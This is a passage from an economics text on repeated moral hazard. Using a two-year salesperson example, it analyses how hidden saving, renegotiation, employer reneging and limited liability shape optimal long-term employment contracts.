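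The firm wants to prevent secret saving because savings help the agent most after a failure. After a first-year success, a small amount of money carried forward adds about twice as much utility if she fails in the second year as if she succeeds, so it narrows the utility gap between success and failure that makes her work. The contract sets that gap at 2, the minimum needed to make her work, so any savings make her prefer to coast. The firm would then have to widen the gap in pay to get effort from her, so it would rather she spent the money in the first year and began the second with little wealth.

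### Saving today and coasting tomorrow

The table shows how much the agent values the rest of the full-commitment contract once she knows the first result, if she can save secretly at zero interest. The best savings for each plan are in brackets.

| Plan | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Save nothing and work | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Save nothing and coast | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Save and work | 1.507 (0.21) | −0.475 (0.18) |
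| Save and coast | 1.629 (0.76) | −0.276 (0.47) |

Coasting alone gains her nothing, and saving alone gains her very little. Doing both, which economists call a double deviation, gains her 0.129 after a success and 0.224 after a failure. Coasting and saving reinforce each other because an agent who plans to coast expects to fail more often, which gives her more reason to save, and savings make failure less painful.

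Secret saving also weakens the first-year incentive. If she plans to save and then coast in the second year, a first-year success is worth only 1.905 more to her than a failure, which is less than the 2 units she needs to make effort worthwhile. With a secret bank account, she would therefore coast in both years.

### The new constraints

The firm can limit its search to contracts under which the agent chooses to save nothing. If a contract led her to save 0.2, the firm could instead pay her 0.2 less in the first year and 0.2 more in the second. She would spend the same amount each year, and the firm's costs would not change if both face the same interest rate. *Principal-agent problems with hidden savings in continuous time* (Nakajima, 2023) uses the same simplification.

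For her to choose zero savings, the contract has to satisfy her own Euler equation:

u′(t₁) = expected value of u′(t₂), given the first-year result

If the agent can save or borrow in secret and her second-year pay is uncertain, the contract can't satisfy the inverse Euler equation, so the firm can no longer divide each reward between the years in the cheapest way. It has to pay her less in the first year and more in the second.

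The Euler equation rules out small changes in saving by an agent who works. The contract must also deter her from saving a larger amount and coasting. Writing t_S and t_F for second-year pay after success and failure, working without savings must be at least as good as the best plan that involves coasting:

u(t₁) + δ[π1·u(t_S) + (1−π1)·u(t_F) − ψ] ≥ the maximum over s of u(t₁ − s) + δ[π0·u(t_S + s/δ) + (1−π0)·u(t_F + s/δ)]

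Savings of s grow to s/δ because the interest rate matches the parties' impatience. If she coasts, she is more likely to end up with the lower pay, so her best s is positive. The right-hand side is therefore strictly greater than what she would get by coasting with no savings. Replacing it with that smaller amount gives a strict inequality, and after u(t₁) and δ cancel, what remains is

u(t_S) − u(t_F) > ψ/Δπ

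The second-year gap must therefore be wider than it would need to be if the agent could not save. *Dynamic Moral Hazard* reaches the same conclusion by comparing two levels of first-year spending, a higher one that suits an agent who will work and a lower one that suits an agent who will shirk. If the contract makes her indifferent between spending more then working and spending less then shirking, she must strictly prefer to work once she has spent the higher amount.

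### The contract in numbers

Suppose the salesperson can secretly save and borrow at zero interest, and the contract binds both sides for both years. Her total utility must still be 1.5 after a first-year success and −0.5 after a failure. The contract below is the cheapest one that delivers these totals and satisfies the new constraints.

| | Firm controls her saving | Secret saving and borrowing |
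|---|---|---|
| First-year utility after success | 1.25 | 1.064 |
| Promise after success | 0.25 | 0.436 |
| First-year utility after failure | 0.25 | −0.056 |
| Promise after failure | −0.75 | −0.444 |
| Second-year utility gap after first-year success | 2 | 2.16 |
| Second-year utility gap after first-year failure | 2 | 2.19 |
| Average first-year pay | 1.297 | 0.996 |
| Average second-year pay | 1.484 | 1.842 |
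| Average total pay | 2.781 | 2.839 |

Secret saving costs the firm 0.058. About 0.033 of this compensates the agent for bearing extra risk in the second year, and the other 0.025 comes from paying her later than the firm would like. The total is about three fifths of the 0.094 by which full commitment reduces the firm's cost, compared with two spot contracts, when the agent cannot save.

The second column shows only one of many workable ways to divide pay between the years. The firm could pay her more in the first year and let her save the difference, and she would still spend the same amount in each year.

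### Solving harder versions

The salesperson chooses between two levels of effort, so we can check every plan she might follow. If effort can take any value, or the relationship lasts longer, there are too many combinations of saving and effort to check. Werning's *Repeated Moral-Hazard with Unmonitored Wealth* instead uses the first-order approach, with one condition for effort and another for saving. The contract then has to depend on her marginal utility from the previous period as well as her promised utility, because her expected marginal utility this period has to match last period's.

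Werning also considers an agent whose interest rate differs from the firm's. If she can save and borrow without limit, the problem has no solution, because she and the firm could profit endlessly by moving money between the two rates. If she cannot borrow and earns less on her savings than the firm does, the best contract leaves her with no savings, since the firm can save for her at a better rate.

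But the double deviation is a large change, so these conditions may not rule it out. Werning suggests solving the simpler problem and then checking whether the agent would follow the resulting contract. If she would not, the solution still gives an upper bound on how well any contract could do.

Ábrahám, Koehne and Pavoni (2011), in *On the first-order approach in principal–agent models with hidden borrowing and lending*, look for conditions under which this check is unnecessary. Their agent chooses effort and savings at the same time, and the result comes a period later. The shortcut is valid under three conditions:

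- The agent does not become more averse to a given gamble as she gets richer.
- Better results are stronger evidence of hard work.
- The probability of a result at or below any given level is log-convex in effort, meaning that its logarithm is convex.

The last condition means, roughly, that effort has sharply diminishing returns. Convexity alone is enough in many one-period models, but here the benefit of effort is multiplied by marginal utility, which depends on savings. Log-convexity is preserved under multiplication, while convexity need not be. The condition therefore limits how much an agent can gain by cutting effort and raising savings together. Ábrahám and colleagues say their argument does not extend easily beyond two periods.

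They also prove that the contract still provides some insurance beyond what the agent could get by saving and borrowing alone. This result doesn't depend on the shortcut. By contrast, in some models where the agent hides her income instead of her effort, secret access to credit can leave the principal with no useful insurance to offer.

### Why both sides would want to rewrite the contract

The wider second-year gap deters the salesperson from saving in the first year. Once that year's spending is over and she has saved nothing, the extra risk no longer has a purpose. She would work for a gap of 2, and because she dislikes risk, the narrower gap would let the firm keep its promise at a lower cost. The firm's cost would fall by 0.032 after a first-year success and by 0.037 after a failure. A new contract that shared this gain would make both better off.

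But if she expects the contract to be rewritten, the original terms no longer deter her from saving. Suppose the firm believes that she has saved nothing and offers a gap of exactly 2. An agent who had saved nothing would be indifferent between working and coasting, so she does better to save in advance and coast. The firm's belief would then be wrong, and the plan in which she saves nothing and works would fail. There are other reasons to renegotiate, but this one comes entirely from secret saving.

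How much effort the firm can get depends on whether effort can vary smoothly. Ábrahám and colleagues report that Chiappori and colleagues, and later Park, found that when the agent chooses from a fixed set of effort levels, under some conditions a contract the parties would never rewrite can implement only the lowest level. But Chade showed that when effort can take any value in a range, the firm can still get more than the minimum without commitment. The bleak result may therefore depend a good deal on the simplifying assumption that the agent can only work or coast.

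### When wealth does not change incentives

The double deviation works because savings make an agent less willing to work for a given reward. Savings don't have this effect if effort costs her money and her utility is exponential (constant absolute risk aversion).

Suppose her utility in a year is −e^(−ηc), where c is what she spends after subtracting k, the cost of any effort, and η measures her risk aversion. If she enters the second year with savings of s, her utility after every result is multiplied by e^(−ηs), whether she works or coasts. The comparison between working and coasting does not change. With the success probabilities of the running example, the required gap in pay, D, satisfies

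e^(−ηD) = (3 − e^(ηk)) / (3e^(ηk) − 1)

If k is 1 and η is 0.2, the gap is about 2.02, however much she has saved. A contract that makes her just willing to work without savings also makes her just willing to work with them, so saving and coasting is no better for her than saving and working. The firm therefore does not need to widen the gap, and there is nothing to renegotiate after she decides how much to save.

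Fudenberg and colleagues showed that short-term contracts can replace long-term ones in this case, even when the agent saves in secret. *Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) studies a long project in the same case. An agent's hidden effort moves the project towards completion, while luck moves it forwards or back. The agent can secretly save and borrow at the same interest rate, r, as the principal. If he has extra savings, his best plan is to keep them and spend the interest each year, which leaves his choice of effort unchanged.

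The principal's payoff is then the value of the project minus the cost in money of what she owes the agent. What she owes doesn't affect how much effort she should ask for. A better deal for the agent always costs the principal money, so they never reach a point where both would gain from a new contract.

Hidden effort in this model acts like a higher cost of effort. If effort a costs the agent φa²/2 and progress has variance σ² per unit of time, the principal behaves as if φ were multiplied by 1 + φηrσ². The extra term, φηrσ², is compensation for risk, and it contains ηr instead of η because the agent spreads any gain or loss over all his future spending. In a two-year relationship with no interest, the salesperson could spread a first-year gain over only two years, so her risk aversion towards first-year pay would be halved.

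The principal can also pay the agent as the work proceeds, compensating him for his effort and risk and adding a bonus or penalty when progress is better or worse than expected. The agent does his own saving. He is always indifferent between staying and leaving, and the principal never wants to change the terms, so neither needs to commit to anything beyond the present.

Secret saving does some harm even in this case, because the principal can no longer strengthen incentives by controlling when the agent spends. The case is also special, since it implies that a millionaire and a person with almost nothing would demand the same compensation for the same gamble. To get such results, Fudenberg and colleagues need conditions that Werning describes as strong in general.

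### When nothing but the relationship backs the promises

So far, a court has enforced the firm's payments. Dilmé and Garrett (2023), in *Relational Contracts*, study a setting without this enforcement. An employer and a worker deal with each other indefinitely. Neither the worker's effort nor the employer's pay can be committed to in advance, but each will end the arrangement if the other breaks it. Output depends only on effort, which the employer can see, so there is no moral hazard in the usual sense. But the employer may not be able to see how much the worker saves.

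The arrangement lasts only if two conditions are met. The employer will make a payment only if it is no larger than the future profit she would lose by refusing, and the worker must prefer staying in the job to living on his savings. A wealthier worker finds leaving more attractive, so he costs the employer more to keep.

#### Private savings

If the worker can save in secret, he is most tempted to spend less from the start, work as agreed until some date, and then stop working for good. The longer he has worked, the more he has earned in total and the less an extra payment is worth to him, so the employer has to pay more for the same effort as time passes. If she could commit to future pay, she would ask for constant effort and raise his pay over time.

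Without commitment, the employer's future profits limit the pay she can credibly promise, and rising pay reduces those profits. If she and the worker are patient enough, she can still sustain efficient effort. Otherwise effort may stay constant for a while, but it eventually starts to fall and continues falling towards a positive level. Lower effort reduces profits, which reduces the pay she can promise and so lowers effort further. The worker spends the same amount in every period, and his savings grow as his pay falls.

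#### Public savings

If the employer can see the worker's spending, the arrangement can specify that too, and either side can end it if he saves more than agreed. When the two are not patient enough to sustain efficient effort from the start, the best arrangement has him spend down his savings early. As he gets poorer, he becomes more willing to work for a given payment. The employer's profits grow, so she can promise more pay and get more effort. The prospect of these profits also makes her early promises more credible.

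| Over time | Private savings | Public savings |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Constant at first in some cases, then falls | Rises |
| Pay | Eventually falls | Rises |
| Consumption | Constant | Starts high and falls |
| Savings | Eventually rise | Fall |
| Employer's future profit | Falls | Rises |

With public savings, the worker's balance approaches a positive level at which the employer can sustain efficient effort, given his reduced wealth. With private savings, effort stays inefficient.

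Public savings also make it easier to sustain efficient effort from the start. Suppose utility is the logarithm of consumption, effort e reduces the worker's utility by e²/2, and his initial savings would let him spend 1 per period forever. Efficient effort is then 0.753. The employer can pay him a constant 0.328 per period if savings are public, but pay has to rise towards 0.377 if they are private. She can keep paying only if the discount factor is at least the highest payment divided by output, which is 0.435 with public savings and 0.5 with private savings. For discount factors between these two values, efficient effort is possible only if she can see what he saves.

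In both this model and the two-year contract, the employer wants the worker to spend early, but for different reasons. The salesperson's firm cannot see her effort, so it wants her to be less insured against a second-year failure. In Dilmé and Garrett's model, the employer sees effort perfectly and wants the worker to have a poorer alternative to staying. They note a similar argument by legal scholars that social norms discouraging employees from saving may make them more dependent on their jobs and easier to motivate. The evidence is anecdotal, and any such effect is hard to separate from the many other reasons people spend what they earn.

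## Would the parties keep to the contract once work has begun?

Renegotiation means that both parties agree to replace the contract with a new one, while reneging means that one party breaks it against the other's will. Full commitment rules out both. Between the two years, renegotiation is harmless, but reneging is a danger. Within a year, after the salesperson has chosen her effort but before the result is known, renegotiation can remove her incentive to work even if neither party reneges.

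### Renegotiation between the years

The two-year contract already fulfills each promise at the lowest cost, so any change between the years that helped one party would hurt the other. The parties therefore have no reason to agree to a new contract, whoever has the bargaining power.

The exception is a contract that requires second-year effort worth less than the extra pay needed to induce it. The two could then agree that she will make little effort for a flat wage, but the best contract would have allowed low effort that year from the start.

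*Contract renegotiation in models of asymmetric information* traces the general problem to contracts that are best when signed but not later, usually because objectives change. Secret saving can create this problem between the years, and so can a floor on pay, as in *Repeated moral hazard and contracts with memory*. In *Renegotiation-proofness in a principal agent model*, Zervos finds that the best renegotiation-proof contract sometimes ends the relationship at random, but only when the full-commitment contract would not survive renegotiation.

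### When the firm would rather not pay

A firm that can break the contract alone compares the cost of its promise with the cost of starting again.

| | After a first-year success | After a first-year failure |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to the salesperson | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Firm's cost of keeping to the contract | 1.828 | 0.453 |
| Firm's cost of a new spot contract | 1.4375 | 1.4375 |
| Firm's gain from reneging | 0.391 | −0.984 |
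| Salesperson's gain from leaving | −0.25 | 0.75 |

If the salesperson expects the firm to renege after a first-year success, her total utility is 1.25 after a success and −0.5 after a failure. The difference is 1.75, less than the 2 she needs, so she would coast in the first year if she signed. But she would refuse to sign, because the contract would be worth less than 0 to her whether she worked or coasted.

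A court can stop this by imposing a penalty above 0.391 for breach, which makes it cheaper for the firm to honour the contract. Smaller damages can also protect her incentive. If the firm has to pay her 0.266 when it dismisses her, she still gets the 0.25 units of utility she expected, without having to work. The firm then spends 1.703 on damages and a newcomer, less than the 1.828 it would spend by honouring the contract. The court has to verify the first-year result but not how hard she worked.

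Where courts are weak, the firm may still keep its word so that later hires will trust it. Suppose it hires a new salesperson every two years, and one broken promise would leave it with only spot contracts from then on. It would lose 0.094 on each later hire, so the discounted number of later hires must exceed about 4.2 to outweigh the immediate gain of 0.391 from breaking the promise. If salespeople can leave after a year, the long-term contract saves only 0.023 per hire, so reputation protects it less well and the required number rises to almost 17. Reputation also fails if there is a known last hire, because the firm would break its promise to that person and everyone would expect it to.

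Hörner and Samuelson (2016), in *Dynamic Moral Hazard without Commitment*, are more optimistic about patient parties. In their model, a principal finances a project each period and the agent can secretly keep the returns. If both are patient enough, the threat of a bad outcome in later periods can replace commitment. The principal's ability to change the project's size each period has a larger effect. Under the principal's preferred arrangement, the project eventually runs at full size and the agent receives only immediate payments, with no deferred rewards.

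### When only the firm knows how reliable it is

The salesperson may not know how tempted the firm will be to break its promise. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies a principal who offers a contract, watches the agent act, and then either honours the contract or takes a default option. Only the principal knows how attractive that option is.

Li's main example is a company that borrows from an investor. An investment of i brings the company 2i and costs the investor i + i²/2. The company promises to repay i with interest at a rate r. If it defaults, a court gives the investor the company's assets instead.

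Suppose first that the investor knows what those assets are worth. A strong company, with assets of at least 0.75, offers a rate of 0.5, receives 0.5 and earns 0.25. A weak company, with assets of 0.1, cannot credibly offer a rate above about 0.092, so it receives that amount and earns 0.083.

If the investor can't tell strong companies from weak ones, a weak company would copy a strong one's offer and default. Both might then offer the same rate. If four companies in five are strong and all offer 0.5, the investor puts in 0.2. Strong companies repay and earn 0.1, while weak ones default and earn 0.3. Both types and the investor do better than if every company offered 0.092.

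Li rules out this outcome with the Intuitive Criterion, a standard rule that people should not attribute an unexpected offer to someone who could only lose by making it. Suppose a company offers a rate just below 0.2. Even an investor certain of repayment would put in slightly less than 0.2. A weak company would lose from the smaller investment and gain nothing from the lower rate, because it never pays the interest. A strong company would save enough interest to earn about 0.16. The investor should therefore conclude that the company is strong. This makes the new offer profitable, so a strong company would abandon the shared rate of 0.5.

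By the main theorem, every principal in any equilibrium that passes this test earns what the least reliable type would earn if its type were known. Here, all companies offer 0.092 and earn 0.083, including those that could have earned 0.25. Stricter penalties for breach would therefore help only if they applied to the least reliable principals, or if agents could see who faced them.

This result does not carry over directly to the salesperson. Li's contract can depend on the agent's action, so there is no hidden effort, and the parties meet only once. As Li notes, earlier studies of repeated relationships found that private information about the principal does affect the contract. The theorem also depends on investors reasoning carefully about unexpected offers. If they treated any unusual offer as a sign of weakness, the more profitable shared rate could persist.

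### After the work but before the result

A salesperson may finish her work in November and learn in January whether the customer will order. In between, the firm can offer her new terms.

Once she has worked under the usual one-year contract, the risk in her pay no longer serves a purpose. The firm can replace the risky pay with a flat wage of 1.25, which is worth 1 to her, and save 0.1875 on average. But she would get the same flat wage if she hadn't worked, so if she expects the offer, she makes no effort and the firm still pays her 1.25.

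The two-year contract has the same weakness in each year. In the first year the saving would be only 0.094, because the contract has already halved the cost of first-year incentives. Salanie and Rey's case for renegotiable contracts does not apply here, because when the salesperson considers the new offer, she knows how hard she worked and therefore how likely the order is.

### Effort becomes random

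*Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1990) shows that the firm cannot get the worker to exert high effort for certain if it can offer her a new contract once work has begun. She has to choose low effort often enough that the firm is reluctant to insure her.

Suppose the firm believes she worked with probability x. It can offer her a choice between flat pay worth v and a risky scheme meant for someone who worked. The risky scheme has to compensate a salesperson who worked, without being more attractive than the flat pay to one who coasted:

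(3/4)u_S + (1/4)u_F = 1

(1/4)u_S + (3/4)u_F = v

Subtracting gives u_S − u_F = 2 − 2v, so more generous flat pay allows a safer scheme for those who worked. Starting from v = 0, a small increase ε costs the firm ε if she coasted and saves it 0.375ε if she worked. The firm leaves the terms alone only if

0.375x ≤ 1 − x

This means x can be at most 8/11, or about 73 per cent. If the firm thought x was 90 per cent, it would offer flat pay worth 0.61. Coasting would then be better than working, so the firm's belief would be wrong.

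The best contract that survives renegotiation lets the agent choose between a flat payment of 0 and the usual one-year contract. She takes the flat payment if she coasted and the one-year contract if she worked. Either way, her utility after the cost of effort is 0, so she is indifferent and willing to work with probability 8/11.

Under renegotiation, the firm pays no more for effort when the agent works, but she works less often. If an order is worth 4, effort under full commitment adds 2 to expected revenue and 1.4375 to pay, a gain of 0.5625. Renegotiation reduces this gain to 0.409.

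An earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg and Tirole (1988), explains why she would choose at random in exactly the way the firm wants. Agents differ slightly in how tiring they find the work. Each agent knows how tiring it is for her and makes a definite choice, with those who find the work easier choosing to work. Effort looks random to the firm because it cannot see these differences.

#### The promise changes how often she works

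For a second year that starts with a promise U, Fudenberg and Tirole's condition for the highest possible x is

x/(1−x) = Δπ·h′(U) / {π1(1−π1)[h′(u_S) − h′(u_F)]}

where u_S and u_F are the utilities from the usual contract that keeps the promise. In the running example, the right-hand side is (8/3)(1 + U/2).

| | U = −0.75 | U = 0 | U = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of effort | 5/8 | 8/11 | 3/4 |
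| Safe pay | −0.609 | 0 | 0.266 |
| Risky pay after success | 0.891 | 2.0625 | 2.516 |
| Risky pay after failure | −0.859 | −0.4375 | −0.234 |

Improving the safe pay costs the firm more when the salesperson is already well off, while the saving from reducing her risk stays the same, so the firm has less reason to renegotiate. A generous promise therefore makes it possible for her to work more often, though it still makes effort more expensive.

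For this reason, the firm might even give her a rent, meaning more than her outside option. In a one-year contract, a rent of 1 would raise the highest probability of effort from 8/11 to 4/5. But the firm has to pay the rent whether or not she works, and in the running example a rent is worthwhile only if an order is worth more than about 30.4.

Fudenberg and Tirole find that whether a rent helps depends on how quickly the agent's risk aversion falls with wealth. A rent can help if the agent has constant relative risk aversion below 1, as with square-root utility. It never helps with logarithmic or exponential utility, because it then does not raise the highest possible probability of effort.

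When effort can take any value in a range, the agent's choice is spread from the lowest level to one above what the firm would want under full commitment. The contract then includes a range of pay schemes, and agents who worked harder choose riskier ones.

Fudenberg and Tirole see a resemblance to executive pay. Many executives can convert a safe bonus into stock options, and much of their pay does not depend on how the firm performs after they retire. In 1980, 83 of the 100 largest American corporations had option plans, while only 14 had plans that restricted the sale of shares. But they call the resemblance a casual impression, and tax rules or a wish for flexibility could produce the same pattern.

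### If the agent makes the offer

Ma (1994), in *Renegotiation and Optimality in Agency Contracts*, lets the agent propose new terms, so the firm can infer something about her effort from her proposal. Ma assumes that if a single level of effort would be best for her under both the old contract and her proposal, the firm believes she chose it. With this restriction, the outcome is the same as if nobody could renegotiate.

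Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, explains why a salesperson's original incentive survives. If she has worked and then asks for more insurance, the firm concludes that she coasted, so she can't get a better deal.

The initial contract must still be designed so that she doesn't gain by coasting and then renegotiating. If it contains only the risky scheme, which costs the firm 0.1875 on average when she coasts, she could coast, admit it, and ask for a flat wage just below 0.1875. The firm would accept, and she would end up about 0.18 units of utility better off than if she had worked. If the contract also offers flat pay of 0, the firm can refuse her request and expect her to take the flat pay of 0.

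*Renegotiation of Sales Contracts* (Matthews, 1995) allows only one pay scheme in a contract and reaches the efficient outcome in another way. The principal sells the project to the agent, who later trades away some of the risk. In an earlier version, *Renegotiation of Sales Contracts under Moral Hazard*, the sale is attractive because it frees the principal from any concern about effort.

If an order is worth 3, for example, the firm can sell the salesperson the year's orders for 0.8125, which is its expected profit under the usual one-year contract. After working, she offers to give the orders back in exchange for the usual pay. The firm accepts because its expected profit is the same. If she coasts and admits it, the orders are worth only 0.75 on average, so she has to pay the firm another 0.0625 whatever happens. If she coasts and pretends to have worked, she gets 0, which is no more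 than she gets by working.

Matthews proves that every equilibrium is as efficient as the full-commitment contract, given a restriction on the principal's beliefs, and that the parties renegotiate in all of them. If the agent can choose from a wide enough range of effort levels, the initial contract must be a sale.

### Several rounds of offers

Wickelgren shows that when the parties know how many rounds there will be, the last person to make an offer does not determine the outcome. If the principal makes an offer in any round, effort is again random and the contract is the one that Fudenberg and Tirole found. A principal who was sure that the agent had worked would use that round to offer full insurance. The agent could not restore the risk with a later proposal, because at least one party would lose by accepting it.

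The problem gets worse if the result might arrive after any round. The agent then has to choose a pay scheme straight away, in case there is no further round. Choosing the safe scheme reveals that she coasted and ends her hope of a better offer, so an agent who coasted sometimes takes the risky scheme and waits. The highest probability of effort the principal can induce is lower than before, and inducing any given probability costs more. Sales and harvests rarely come in on a fixed date, so this may be the more realistic case.

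### Making renegotiation expensive

The parties could add a clause forbidding any change to the contract, but courts generally refuse to enforce such clauses. *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026) cites a 1919 judgment by Justice Cardozo: "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." The paper proposes a contract that leaves both parties free to renegotiate but makes it unprofitable for the principal to try.

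If the firm proposes new terms, the original contract allows the salesperson to report this privately. A coin toss that only she sees then makes her original terms better or worse. She keeps them if she wins and accepts the firm's offer if she loses.

Suppose the toss raises or lowers her utility by 1, whatever the sales result, and the firm offers the flat wage of 1.25. If she wins, she keeps an improved contract that costs the firm 3.1875 on average. If she loses, she takes the 1.25. The firm's expected cost therefore rises from 1.4375 to 2.219 instead of falling by the intended 0.1875, so the firm would do better not to make the offer.

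Attar and colleagues prove that a contract of this kind, which sends the agent private messages, makes the agent work for certain and gives the same result as full commitment. The messages must stay private while the parties might renegotiate, or the principal could adapt the new offer to them. They must become verifiable when the original contract pays out. The paper includes code for a blockchain contract that can do both without a trusted third party. The proof overturns the usual conclusion that renegotiation must make effort random, but only if the parties can use such a contract.

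### Renegotiating on purpose

If a contract can cover everything the parties might later agree to, renegotiation can never help them because, as *Contract renegotiation in models of asymmetric information* points out, they could have written the new terms into the original contract. Renegotiation can help when some terms are too costly to write down or impossible to enforce. Huberman and Kahn (1988), in *Strategic renegotiation*, give an early example in which complex contracts cost more, so the parties do better to sign a contract they expect to replace.

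In *Renegotiation of long-term contracts as part of an implicit agreement*, Kostadinov (2021) studies a principal and an agent who can both see effort but can't prove it in court. The principal might promise a bonus for hard work, but the contract can't force her to pay it. If she is impatient, the threat of losing future cooperation may not be enough to make her pay.

Kostadinov's solution is a two-period contract with deliberately bad terms for the second period. These terms pay a very high salary after high output and a very low one after low output. Each period runs as follows:

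1. The agent works, and the principal pays a bonus for the effort she has seen.
2. If both have kept their word, they replace the bad terms with a new copy of the original two-period contract.
3. If the agent shirked, he can expect no bonus under the bad terms. The risk of a very low salary makes them worth no more to him than his outside option.
4. If the principal withheld the bonus, the agent can refuse her next offer and insist on the bad terms. Both now expect her to add a bonus when output is low, so the terms become very valuable to him and very expensive for her.

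The same terms can therefore punish either party, depending on what both expect to happen next. If salaries can be high enough, the threat to the principal can support any bonus. Kostadinov proves that the parties can then do as well as they could if effort were enforceable, however impatient they are. If they are impatient and do not plan to renegotiate, they cannot achieve that outcome when it requires costly effort.

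The agent must be extremely averse to very low pay and unable to save against it, or the bad terms would not hurt him. The principal must also be unable to avoid paying the high salaries. If she can shut down the firm, the threat against her is limited and the best outcome generally cannot be achieved.

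## What changes when the agent does not mind risk but cannot be fined?

Most of the contracts so far make the salesperson pay the firm after at least some failures. The law may forbid such fines, or she may not have the money. *Limited liability* means that her pay cannot fall below a floor, which here is 0. To isolate the floor's effect from that of risk, suppose that she is also risk-neutral, so she values a gamble at its average and a unit of money is always worth one unit of utility to her. She no longer cares whether her pay is smooth, which removes Rogerson's reason for linking the two years, but the floor gives the firm a different reason to link them.

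### The rent from a job

If the firm could fine a risk-neutral salesperson, it would lose nothing by not seeing her effort, so a long-term contract would have nothing to improve. The firm could pay her 1.5 after a success and fine her 0.5 after a failure. Her pay would average 1, which just covers her effort. Schmitz (2012), in *Job Design with Conflicting Tasks Reconsidered*, notes that the principal could also sell the agent the right to the revenue for an up-front payment.

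With the floor, the firm cannot pay the agent less than 0 after a failure. A success must still be worth 2 more to her than a failure, so the firm pays her 0 after a failure and 2 after a success, or 1.5 on average. Her effort costs her 1, so she keeps a rent of 0.5.

In general, the bonus is ψ/Δπ and the rent is π0ψ/Δπ. The rent exists because a salesperson who coasts still lands an order a quarter of the time and collects the bonus. If coasting never produced an order, π0 would be 0 and so would the rent. With no fines, the participation constraint no longer matters, because she can always sign, coast and get at least 0. If she could pay a fine of up to 0.2, her rent would fall from 0.5 to 0.3.

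Two spot contracts therefore cost the firm 3 and give her a total rent of 1.

### Next year's rent as this year's reward

The firm can save money by making the agent's second-year rent depend on success in the first year. Schmitz (2005), in *Should Contractual Clauses that Forbid Renegotiation Always be Enforced?*, solves a two-period model of this kind with two levels of effort. The running example's probabilities and effort cost illustrate the model numerically.

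Suppose the firm commits at the start to ask for second-year effort only after a first-year success. After a success, it offers the agent 2 for a second order, which makes the second year worth 0.5 to her. After a failure, it offers her nothing and she coasts, so the second year is worth 0. Landing the first order now brings her the first-year bonus plus the second-year rent of 0.5. These must total 2, so the bonus can fall to 1.5.

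The firm pays nothing unless the agent lands the first order, which happens with probability 3/4. If she does, it pays 1.5 for that order and 1.5 on average in the second year. Its expected cost is 3/4 × 3 = 2.25, which is 0.75 less than with two spot contracts. Half of the saving comes from the smaller first-year bonus and half from paying nothing in the second year if she fails in the first.

The firm can make this saving only by giving up some effort. Let F be her expected utility from both years together after a first-year failure. A success has to be worth F + 2, so her expected utility when she signs is F + 3/4 × 2 − 1, or F + 0.5. Any increase in F therefore raises her rent by the same amount. If the firm wants her to work after a failure, F must be at least 0.5 and her total rent at least 1.

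Making second-year pay depend on the first-year result therefore does not, by itself, save the firm money. For example, the firm could pay her nothing for the first order, 2 for a second-year order after a first-year failure, and 4.67 for a second-year order after a first-year success. She would work in both years, but the average cost would still be 3. Schmitz's paper on job design proves that the firm gains nothing by giving two independent tasks to the same person if it always wants effort on both.

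Because she doesn't care when the firm pays her, the contract that costs 2.25 can also be a quota, where the firm pays her 4 if she lands both orders and nothing otherwise. Nieken and Schmitz tested this kind of contract in the laboratory.

### What the threat costs

After a first-year failure, her chance of landing a second-year order is 1/4 instead of 3/4. If an order is worth D, this lowers the firm's expected revenue by D/2. A first-year failure has probability 1/4, so the expected loss is D/8, which is less than the saving of 0.75 if D is below 6.

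The table shows the firm's expected profit above what it would earn with no effort in either year.

| Value of an order (D) | Effort in every case | No second-year effort after a failure | Best choice with full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.063 | 0 (no effort) |
| 2.9 | −0.1 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.463 | 0.463 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 7 | 4 | 3.875 | 4 |

The middle column is 7D/8 − 2.25, which is positive when D is above about 2.57. A spot contract is worthwhile only when D is above 3. A firm whose orders are worth 2.9 would therefore not pay for effort under spot contracts, but it gains from a two-year contract because the second-year rent also helps to motivate the agent in the first year.

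As orders become more valuable, the firm therefore moves from no incentives to a quota, and then to a fixed commission of 2 per order. Kräkel and Schöttner's *Optimal Sales Force Compensation* (2014) finds the same sequence in its own model of hidden effort over time. A fixed salary is best when revenue is low relative to the cost of effort, a quota bonus when it is intermediate, and a commission when it is high.

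### When nobody believes the threat

Suppose the first year ends in failure and the firm has committed to offering the agent nothing in the second. Getting her to work in the second year would cost the firm 1.5 and raise expected revenue by D/2, so if D is above 3, the firm would rather offer her the usual bonus of 2 after all. She would accept, because the bonus gives her a rent of 0.5.

If she expects this offer, she knows the second year will be worth 0.5 to her whatever happens in the first. A first-year bonus of 1.5 is then too small, so she coasts. The firm has to raise the bonus to 2, which brings its cost back to 3.

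The agent's bargaining power in the new negotiation makes no difference, because if the firm expects to revise the contract, it can write second-year effort into the original one and leave nothing to negotiate. The firm also can't make its threat credible by promising her a flat payment after a failure. If it already owed her 0.3, replacing that payment with the bonus would cost only 1.2 more, so the firm would be even more tempted to offer the bonus.

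When D is between 2.57 and 3, the contract stays in place. After a failure, the firm won't want to pay 1.5 for the agent's effort, because the effort is worth less than that to the firm. The effort is still worth more than the 1 unit it costs the agent, so both could gain if she paid the firm for a chance to earn the bonus, but she has no money.

After a success, the firm might like to save the 1.5 it expects to pay, but the agent won't give up her rent without compensation. If the firm bought her out with a flat 0.5, it would save only 1 and lose D/2, which is more than 1. The two would therefore not agree to change the contract, and a court can stop the firm from breaking it.

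The firm's profit above the no-effort level therefore drops from about 0.375 to 0 as D rises past 3. It then grows again, but until D reaches 6 it stays below what the firm could earn if it could commit to carrying out its threat.

### Too good to be financed

Ohlendorf and Schmitz (2012) point out in *Repeated moral hazard and contracts with memory* that a firm may prefer a less valuable project because of this drop. In their words, a project may be "too good" to be financed.

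In the example, a failure is worth 0. The firm's total expected profit is 1.74 when an order is worth 2.9, but only 1.65 when an order is worth 3.1. If starting the business costs 1.7, an investor would fund it when orders are worth 2.9 but not when they are worth 3.1. With more valuable orders, the firm is too tempted to give the agent another chance after a failure, and this raises the pay she needs for first-year effort.

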